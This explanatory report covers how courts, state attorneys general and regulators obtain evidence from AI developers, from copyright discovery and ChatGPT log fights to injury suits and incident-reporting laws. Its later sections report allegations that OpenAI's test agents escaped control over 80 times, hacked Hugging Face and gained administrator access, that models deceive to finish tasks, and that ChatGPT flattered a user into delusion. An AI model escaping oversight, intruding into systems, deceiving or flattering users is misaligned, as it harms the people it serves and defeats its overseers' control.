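Judges sometimes reject restrictions that companies propose. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Meta's Llama models, Meta wanted to limit the authors' lawyers to five paper copies of any source code and make them ask for more. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson rejected the limit in a *Discovery Order* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He thought locked storage and a record of everyone who inspected the code were enough, and that Meta's rule could involve the company in the lawyers' work with their experts. But ten months later, in another *Discovery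 Order* (2024), he denied the authors more source code because they hadn't shown they had properly asked for it.

If inspection doesn't work, a judge can order the company to hand over the material instead. The book authors suing OpenAI had trouble navigating a GPT-4 dataset under the inspection rules, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI ordered to turn over "English Colang Dataset" to book authors* (2025), and in January 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce it. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training* (2025) reports that the authors got the complete dataset in its original format, while the judge kept its size secret and told the parties to write stricter security rules.

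### Who does the searching

Training data is too large to read, so someone has to write software to search it, and the two sides often argue over who should do it. OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines (simulated computers) and left them to search for their own articles. Cen and colleagues, who studied evidence in AI lawsuits, report that the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one machine disappeared in November 2024. The newspapers said OpenAI's engineers had erased them, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer reliably trace where their articles had gone.

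The newspapers then sent OpenAI nearly 500 million requests for admission, by OpenAI's count. These are written statements that the other side must admit or deny. The parties eventually agreed on two ways to search the training data, by web address and by six-word sequences from the articles. These searches can miss an article that another website paraphrased or republished with changes.

An inspection also covers only what the company has found and made available. In *Kadrey*, the authors' lawyers learned of one Meta database only because a document they had received linked to it. The database recorded approvals for acquiring training data, and the lawyers said Meta had never searched it. They also said that a storage folder Meta first searched in September 2025 held evidence of pirate-library downloads that the company had denied making. A judge allowed further discovery that November,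 five months after ruling that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use, a defense to copyright infringement.

A California federal judge has also questioned Meta's list of the magazines it used for training. Meta had disclosed only nine issues from a 17-year period, which the judge said seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

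### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it repeated their articles to users. In November 2024, nearly a year after the Times sued, they learned that OpenAI had not been preserving all the logs. At a hearing two months later, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang suggested that people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete those conversations, a remark quoted in a *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025) on sampling. Such deletions would make copying look rarer in the surviving logs than it was.

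On May 13, 2025, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). It argued that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP* (2025), he reasoned that the court could infer that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

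OpenAI's objection had some merit. Preserving a chat is much less intrusive than disclosing it, but someone who deleted a chat about an illness had good reason to think it was gone. The judges were also guessing about why people delete chats. But nobody could have checked that guess after OpenAI had deleted the chats, so waiting for better evidence would have settled the question in OpenAI's favor.

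OpenAI's duty to keep saving everything ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving logs linked to web domains that the newspapers identified.

The newspapers also wanted more logs than the 20 million OpenAI argued for. OpenAI's expert, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, considered 20 million statistically valid, according to The Decoder. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 reproduces a newspaper article. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 14 percent. A sample five times as large would narrow that to about 6 percent. But a sample of any size would underestimate the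 rate if the users who copied articles had deleted their chats.

OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. It told users in a public statement that the demand "risks your privacy without actually helping resolve the lawsuit", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs to crack down*. Wang ordered it to produce the logs anyway, and in December 2025 she refused to reconsider. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she found OpenAI had not identified any law or facts she had overlooked. A separate order gave the same logs to the authors, which OpenAI (2025) complained about in a further objection. In January 2026, Stein upheld the production of the logs.

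In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs would probably show less copying. In July the Times and 16 other media organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

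The Oakland man could use the same method. If Tarn added a medical safety filter after the man's stroke, his experts could compare logs from before and after the change and estimate how many other users had received similar advice.

### Why the Times kept its own AI logs

OpenAI and Microsoft also asked the Times for more than 80,000 log entries from ChatExplorer, the newspaper's internal AI tool built on OpenAI's models. They argued that the entries would show people using the models in ways that don't infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times' Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025).

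Wang denied the request for the Times' AI tool logs in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that she thought the companies had misunderstood which "use" matters to a fair-use defense. She also found the request disproportionate. K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026) reports that the Times had estimated its review would take more than 1,300 hours, or about a minute per entry. The Times would have spent much of that time checking for privileged material, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (2025).

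OpenAI had to produce 20 million logs, while the Times didn't have to produce 80,000. ChatGPT's answers to the public were central to the newspapers' claims. OpenAI had little need for the Times's logs, since it had millions of its own with which to show harmless uses of its models.

### What each kind of access can prove

The copyright plaintiffs mainly needed training data and logs, but a person injured by a chatbot's advice would also need other evidence. The table shows how six kinds of access would apply to the Oakland man's claim.

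| Access | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | How that exact model answers thousands of test questions, with or without Tarn's filters | Whether anyone at Tarn knew of the danger |
| Source code | Which instructions and filters Tarn added around the model | What the model itself had learned to say |
| Training data | Whether Tarn trained the model on bad medical advice, or on examples of safe answers | How the model answers in practice |
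| Chat logs | What the chatbot told the man, and how often it told others the same thing | Why it gave those answers |
| Documentation, such as test reports and design decisions | What Tarn knew, and which precautions it rejected | The results of tests that Tarn never ran |
| Ability to question the model | Whether the version now running gives dangerous answers | How an earlier version answered |

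In a negligence case, documentation is usually the most valuable of these. The technical material matters more if Tarn denies that its chatbot was dangerous, or if the man's experts suspect that Tarn's own tests were poor.

Code can be uninformative without the data it runs on. Teachers in Houston sued their school district over software that rated them by their students' test scores. The teachers' expert saw some of the source code but couldn't reproduce any teacher's score, because each score depended on the data for every other teacher.

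The wording of a request also affects what plaintiffs receive. In *Kadrey*, the authors asked for the examples Meta had used to train its models to behave safely. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374* (2025), Hixson ordered Meta to produce the examples about intellectual property but not those about suicide, weapons and ten other subjects, because the authors' request concerned only copyrighted material. One of the refused categories was "specialized advice", which a plaintiff in a suit like the Oakland man's might request first.

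### When the version that caused the harm is gone

Developers often replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. If Tarn did so three months after the man's stroke, an expert who questioned the chatbot a year later would be testing a different model. The new model might be safer because Tarn had fixed the problem, or it might be worse in some new way.

Saving the old weights isn't always enough. The answer the man received also depended on Tarn's hidden instructions to the model, its filters, the earlier messages in the conversation and perhaps a web search. The expert would need all of these, along with software and hardware that can still run the old model. Some of them may no longer exist. In the Times case, an earlier version of Bing's search index was unavailable because Microsoft constantly updates it.

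A chatbot's answers also vary, so one harmless reply proves little. In the Tarn researcher's test, the chatbot gave dangerous advice in 38 of 1,000 conversations. An expert who had only 20 conversations with the same version would have a 46 percent chance of seeing no dangerous advice.

A company can reasonably object to preserving everything. In a declaration for OpenAI, Ryder (2024) said that only a handful of a model's many versions become products, and that gathering useful information about each version would take months or years, if it was possible at all. But an injured person normally needs only the version he used. His lawyer can write to the company soon after the injury and ask it to save that version with its instructions and filters. If he first contacts a lawyer a year later, the company may no longer have that version.

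Data that a company says it doesn't have may still exist. *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Florida case that ended in a $243 million verdict, concerned a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot killed a woman standing beside a parked car. Shortly after the crash, the Tesla car sent a record of it to the company's servers and deleted its own copy. The company said it couldn't find the record. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the data from the car's computer, along with signs that the upload had succeeded, and the company located its copy. It said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

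The Benavides plaintiffs could prove that Tesla had received the data because a computer from the car survived. A chatbot user has no comparable evidence, because the user's phone shows the conversation but the model, the filters and the records of what they did are on the developer's servers.

### Having to justify access before getting it

A judge who doubts that a plaintiff needs the source code may ask what it would show, but the plaintiff often can't answer without seeing the code. Cen and colleagues think this circular demand recurs in disputes over AI evidence. They call the result the "privatization of proof", because the company both holds the evidence and can demand reasons for releasing it.

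They examined 13 cases or groups of cases, mostly American, over matters such as copyright, hiring and government benefits. They found disputes over access to models, data, documentation and logs, and they also found that plaintiffs lacked expertise, computing power and the technical tools that developers use. If Tarn gave the Oakland man's lawyer a copy of its weights, the lawyer would still need specialists and expensive computers to examine them.

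In a suit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, the plaintiffs asked for data from any tests of whether one of its tools was biased. Workday replied that no such data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday's fact sheet described statistical tests for bias, but the judge accepted the company's answer.

The largest set of rulings in the study concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Defendants wanted its source code to look for errors. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with a dispute over the code, and judges refused to order its release in 21 of them. All 24 were criminal cases, so the figure is a poor guide to a suit against an AI developer. Criminal defendants generally have narrower rights to discovery than parties to a civil suit, and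 the program belonged to an outside company, Cybergenetics, rather than the prosecution.

In each of the three exceptions, the defendant could cite errors that independent reviewers had found in similar software. In one, *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey appeals court noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 studies supporting TrueAllele. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defense see the code, but only if it took notes by hand, worked under video surveillance, and accepted an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court thought these terms would make a meaningful review impossible.

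Civil judges can more easily let a party look for evidence before it has proved its case. In *Kadrey*, Hixson wrote that the authors didn't have to prove their case to obtain discovery, only to show that the search was worthwhile. In an Idaho suit over software that cut disabled people's care budgets, the plaintiffs obtained the data behind the software and the weight it gave to each factor. They also asked for tests of the software's accuracy and learned that the state had never run any.

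Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to make such rulings more consistent. The judge first asks whether the plaintiff is unable to prove the claim now but could prove it with the company's level of access. If so, the judge works out a baseline, which is the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the basis of the claim. For the Oakland man, this might be the ability to question the version he used. The request passes the second part if:

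benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

In the third part, Tarn can offer a substitute that serves the same purpose and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. Suppose questioning the old version is worth $3 million to the man and exposes Tarn to an expected loss of $1 million, a ratio of 3. A request for Tarn's test reports has a benefit of $2 million and a risk of $500,000, so its ratio is 4 and it passes.

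The second part is flawed because Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. They expect requests for a model's weights to fail, but if Tarn's model cost $500 million to train, and an inspection carried a 1 percent chance of losing that amount, the risk would be $5 million and the benefit 100 times as large. Requests for the most expensive secrets would pass most easily, even if the secrets proved little. A judge would do better to measure benefit by how much the evidence would help to decide the case.

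The third part is more practical, because the two sides argue about what kind of access would be enough rather than whether the plaintiff gets any. If Tarn can't run the old model, it might offer saved test results or a search of its logs. It could even agree to let the jury assume that the missing evidence was unfavorable to the company. That assumption might be enough for the Oakland man to win, but the public would learn nothing about how Tarn had tested its chatbot.

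## What have AI lawsuits shown so far about developers' safety work?

AI lawsuits have made public much about how OpenAI's founders fell out and where several developers got their training data, but almost nothing about how any developer tests its models for danger. The best-known claim about testing, that OpenAI crammed months of safety checks on one model into a week, comes from employees' accounts that the press reported in 2024. The most important recent disclosure is that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI admitted this to California's attorney general before the state sued.

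### What has come out of the courts

The table covers the leading private cases and includes only company material that reached the public through a court. It excludes lawyers' allegations, leaks to journalists, anything a developer chose to publish, and chats that a user's family already had.

| Case | How long it has run | Company material now public |
|---|---|---|
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | 23 months from filing to the fair-use ruling of June 2025 | Staff messages about pirated books |
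| *New York Times v. Microsoft* | Two and a half years by July 2026, and unfinished then | Filings about how OpenAI stores ChatGPT's logs, but not the logs themselves |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | 21 months from the federal complaint to the verdict | Emails, diary entries, depositions and trial testimony |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | About a year, then a settlement | A ruling that recounts how Anthropic acquired pirated books |
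| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | 15 months, then a settlement | Little beyond the court filings |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | 15 months so far | OpenAI's written defense, but no test results that later suits quote |

The Tumbler Ridge conversations will join this list if OpenAI releases them on December 8.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for breaking a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, according to Fortune (2026).

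The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and included 11 days of live testimony, more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also manages the federal social media litigation, adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as Scripps News reports. Because the case turned on timing, the court did not decide whether the evidence proved a broken promise. Musk said he would appeal.

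Much of that evidence was about money and control. Brockman had to read to the jury from his diary, where he had asked himself in 2017 what would take him to $1 billion. The newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright had won access to the diary in March.

The evidence closest to safety came from people who had tried to remove Altman in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had written memos accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memos under oath, and he conceded that some of what he had believed was secondhand. A transcript was online by November 2025. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board had little confidence in the information it was getting. This testimony matters because directors can't oversee safety reviews if they can't rely on what managers tell them. But it concerns Altman's honesty and doesn't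 reveal what any test found.

On OpenAI's side, an employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

Some stories that might be credited to Musk's suit came from elsewhere. OpenAI itself published some of its early emails with Musk to rebut him. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI describes a December 2022 board meeting at which Altman said a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4. When directors asked for proof, they learned that some of the features had not been approved. This is one of the most specific public claims about a safety review at any developer. The complaint's surrounding account draws heavily on a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with more than 100 people.

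### Pirated books

In *Kadrey*, filings unsealed in early 2025 showed Meta's staff discussing LibGen, an online library of pirated books. One engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". According to a memo, the team had approval to use LibGen after raising the matter with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

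This evidence shows that engineers at AI developers write down their doubts, and that lawyers can use discovery to trace a questionable decision up to the person who approved it. It doesn't show whether a model is safe. A lawyer in an injury case would hope to find similar messages about a chatbot's release.

### Raine and the one-week test

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They already had their son's conversations with ChatGPT, which make up the most disturbing part of their complaint. Their main allegation about OpenAI's safety work is that the company shortened its testing of GPT-4o, the model he used.

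Florida repeats the allegation in more detail. It alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before that release. When safety staff asked for more time, according to the state, Altman personally overruled them.

This allegation rests on an employee's remark that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and on the testing team's acknowledgment that the process had been "squeezed". The press had reported the employee's remark by July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued. Another injury complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), quotes an employee to the same effect. These complaints repeat a few people's accounts without confirming them, so the number of suits making the allegation may make it look better documented than it is. If the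 Raines' lawyers have obtained better evidence, it had not appeared in Florida's complaint by June 2026.

The allegation is also less relevant to the Raine case than it first appears, because the team that felt rushed evaluates catastrophic risks. In 2024 OpenAI's framework for those tests covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not self-harm. An extra month of such tests might not have changed anything ChatGPT said to a suicidal teenager. The haste is still evidence of how OpenAI weighed safety against a deadline, and a jury might find it persuasive.

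Discovery could also show the test schedule, the requests for more time, Altman's replies, and whether anyone tested long conversations with distressed users. The same records would matter in many cases. Florida alleges that GPT-4o was also used by Jesse Van Rootselaar in Tumbler Ridge, by two other young men who died, and by Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough.

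Plaintiffs can prove some things without OpenAI's files. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's chats and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. One man's chats can't show how often ChatGPT does this with other users. OpenAI has also published damaging admissions voluntarily. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, and in April 2025 it acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous".

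Newer suits raise harder questions about what OpenAI should have tested. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, sued in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Testing the chatbot with direct questions about suicide could miss this behavior. The family's lawyers would need to know whether OpenAI ever simulated months of conversation with a teenager.

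### Florida and the eight states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman personally. The state alleges negligence and unfair and deceptive practices, including falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings".

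Of the 128 footnotes to the complaint's factual allegations, 23 cite the *New Yorker* article and 10 cite complaints in private injury suits, which are themselves allegations. Another eight cite diary entries, depositions or testimony from Musk's case, sometimes through news reports. Most of the rest cite journalism, academic studies and OpenAI's own statements. None cites a document that Florida forced OpenAI to hand over. Most of the internal warnings in the complaint are ones that employees described to reporters or posted online.

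On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The attorneys general mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and other consumers that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, and they also accuse the company of misusing children's data.

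Bernard and Hendrix describe evidence much like Florida's, including whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's petition also cites suits by bereaved parents. Several states had subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety by June (Fortune, 2026), so some attorneys general may hold documents they haven't made public. OpenAI replied to the October suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

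In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Florida, citing the *New Yorker*, alleges that the team got 1 or 2 percent, mostly on old machines. The two figures may not be comparable. If the company's total computing power later grew tenfold, the team could receive everything OpenAI had promised and still have only 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI's allocation records would show whether it kept its promise, and a deception claim gives the states a reason to demand them.

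### California and the escaped agents

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). This suit is about what happens inside the company before a product exists, while the other suits concern a product that people use.

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it. California alleges that OpenAI had removed or left out safeguards it builds into its public models, and had "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI's monitoring records and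 staff messages would show whether it missed those signs or ignored them, which would be much worse.

On August 3, 15 state attorneys general (2026), including six of the eight who sued in October, had already written to Altman about the incident. They wanted OpenAI to stop the tests involved until it could show that it controlled them. Alabama then demanded all potentially relevant documents, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

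The admission of more than 80 losses of control is the closest thing yet to an internal safety statistic from a dispute of this kind. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many tests were run. A loss of control might be an agent opening one forbidden web page, or it might be an incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Eighty incidents in 1,000 tests would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million. California says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of the incidents and answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may have security reasons for withholding some details, since a full account of how agents escaped could help others repeat the attacks.

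These suits are too new to have revealed much. By December 5, Florida's had run for six months, the eight states' for seven weeks, and California's for less than three weeks.

### Which claim leads to which evidence

The table shows the internal evidence that each type of claim makes relevant.

| Claim | Evidence it makes relevant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or death | Tests of the kind of answer that did the harm, staff warnings, the decision to launch | *Raine* |
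| Copyright | Sources of training data, messages about licenses, tests of filters against copying | *New York Times v. Microsoft* |
| Breach of a charitable promise | Founders' emails, board records | *Musk v. OpenAI* |
| Deceiving consumers | The results behind each public claim about safety | Florida and the eight states |
| Antitrust | Messages and meetings between developers | Subscribers' suit of September 2026 |
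| Public nuisance and unfair practices in testing | Incident records, containment, monitoring of unreleased models | California |

A deception claim can cover more of a company's safety work than an injury claim because the company's own statements determine what is relevant. Suppose Tarn's website promises that, before release, every model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with toxins. Tarn's report found that its chatbot gave useful help in nine of 60 attempts, or 15 percent. The report is unrelated to the Oakland man's stroke, but it would be the main exhibit in a state's deception case. If Tarn had said only that it cared about safety, a judge might treat that as sales talk too vague to be false, and the report would matter much less.

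OpenAI says that safety is "core to our mission", which would be hard to disprove. Its framework for catastrophic risks is more specific. Florida alleges that the framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified experts and outside auditors. A lawyer can compare a requirement like that with what the company did.

The antitrust suit might also reveal safety evidence, although it objects to an alleged slowdown in AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that paying subscribers accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow down. If executives discussed this, they probably discussed what worried them, perhaps including unpublished results. But the subscribers rely heavily on the executives' public statements, and in *Twombly* the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust complaint that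 inferred a secret agreement from public conduct.

### Loss of control, unreleased models and weapons

California's suit offers the most direct way to get evidence about loss of control. The state has to show what OpenAI knew about its agents and how the company contained them, so the records of the 80 incidents are plainly relevant. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew its models often behave deceptively to complete a task, which would justify asking for tests of that behavior. Iowa's separate claim about agent testing could lead to some of the same records.

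Developers also use unreleased models internally, for instance to write code and help build the next model. California's suit covers this only in part, because it focuses on training and testing. But the state alleges that experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access, and investigating that would mean finding out what the company lets its models do. Some of the October suits go further and seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). To oppose such an order, OpenAI might have to disclose how it uses AI to build AI and what its tests of those models found.

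Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological or chemical weapon are harder to obtain through discovery, because the shooting cases concern guns, explosives and warnings to the police. A state could seek them through a deception claim, as in the Tarn example, but it would have to persuade the judge that ordinary consumers care about such tests when they choose a chatbot. In Florida, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably.

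The one-week test of GPT-4o gives plaintiffs an indirect way to seek records of weapons tests. OpenAI allegedly rushed those tests along with other checks, so any plaintiff who relies on that allegation, including the Raines, has a reason to request the records. OpenAI would answer that weapons tests have no connection to a suicide. A judge might compromise by ordering OpenAI to produce the testing schedule and the staff's complaints but not the results.

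## What can governments obtain that private plaintiffs cannot?

Governments can question an AI developer before its products hurt anyone, and can ask about dangers that no plaintiff could sue over. The European Union can test a developer's models without first persuading a judge that it needs access. But governments often keep what they learn confidential, and a company can delay a demand for months by contesting it.

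### Demands that need no plaintiff

Most state attorneys general can order a company to supply documents or answers before anyone has filed a lawsuit. The order is called a civil investigative demand or, in some states, a subpoena. Suppose an attorney general suspects that Tarn is lying when it advertises that its models refuse 99 percent of requests for help with toxins. The state could immediately demand the report on the 60 toxin attempts, without needing an injured customer or having to survive a motion to dismiss. Tarn could ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand. If Tarn ignored it, the state would have to ask a judge to enforce it.

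The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can make similar demands. It sent one to OpenAI in 2023, and the public learned about it only because the *Washington Post* obtained a copy.

The FTC can also order companies to write special reports for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how each company tests for harm to children before and after release. Megan Garcia's lawyers had to sue Character Technologies before they could require it to answer such questions, while the FTC could question all seven companies at once.

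These studies are slow. The FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. The report mostly described the companies as a group. At the same pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in about June 2029. In the meantime, the agency can use the companies' answers to start an enforcement case, but it generally has to keep them confidential.

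Governments can require companies to report crashes even when no one suspects a problem. In 2021 the federal highway safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. Under the 2025 version of the order, they have five days to report the most serious crashes. The agency publishes the data, which lets outsiders compare companies, although Tesla redacts nearly all its descriptions of what happened.

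The company also writes the report and may do so dishonestly. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise's report to the agency left out the dragging. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

A congressional committee can subpoena documents on almost any subject Congress could legislate on. Committees do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, and they can publish what they receive, as one did with the tobacco companies' documents. But the majority party usually controls the subpoenas. If someone refuses to comply, the committee has to ask prosecutors or a court for help, which can take longer than the time left before the next election.

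The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the broadest technical powers. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It can demand documents by a deadline and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model. For that evaluation, it can appoint outside experts and seek access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. In Tarn's case, the office could run 6,000 toxin tests of its own instead of relying on the company's 60.

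A developer that refuses access or gives false answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the same maximum applies to failing to report incidents.

| | Private lawsuit | State attorney general | FTC | Crash-reporting order | Congress | European AI Office |
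|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An injury and a valid complaint | Possible breach of state law | Possible breach, or a study | A covered crash | A subject for legislation | A model the AI Act covers |
| Scope | Evidence relevant to the claims | Matters relevant to the possible breach | Wide range of business practices | Facts of each crash | Almost anything | Documents, answers and the model |
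| Speed | Often more than a year | Weeks, or months if contested | Weeks for answers, years for a study | Five days for serious crashes | Weeks, or years if contested | Deadline in each request |
| Who pays the investigators | Plaintiff's law firm | State, or outside firms paid from the award | Federal government | Federal government | Federal government | EU |
| Technical staff | Hired experts | Usually few | Some | Vehicle engineers | Very few | Specialists and outside experts |
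| Secrecy | Protective order | Varies by state | Confidential by law | Company can claim confidentiality | Committee decides | Must protect trade secrets |
| Enforcement | Judge's order and penalties | State court | Federal court | Daily fines | Contempt or a lawsuit | Large fines |
| What the public sees | Unsealed filings and trial exhibits | Mostly complaints and settlements | Complaints, settlements and study reports | Published data with redactions | Hearings, reports and released documents | Whatever the Commission publishes |

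The routes differ in whether the people who receive the results can interpret them. A state lawyer who receives Tarn's toxin report may need an outside expert to explain whether nine successes in 60 attempts is alarming, while the AI Office employs people who could judge that themselves.

### What developers must report without being asked

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 added a third set of rules in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model that summarizes their assessment of those risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's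 Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold. It also requires published frameworks but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, which no other state required when Illinois passed the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

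Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the models' risks and publish a summary of their training data. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

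These laws would probably not have led to the disclosure of the Tarn researcher's memo about prescription drugs. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Oakland man's stroke falls far short of that. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations might not qualify either, since no single incident would have injured enough of them.

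The toxin report is closer to what SB 53 covers, but Tarn could publish a summary that omitted the figure of nine in 60 and the manager's decision to release the product anyway. Developers can also redact trade secrets and details that might endanger the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so most readers will see only an anonymized annual summary.

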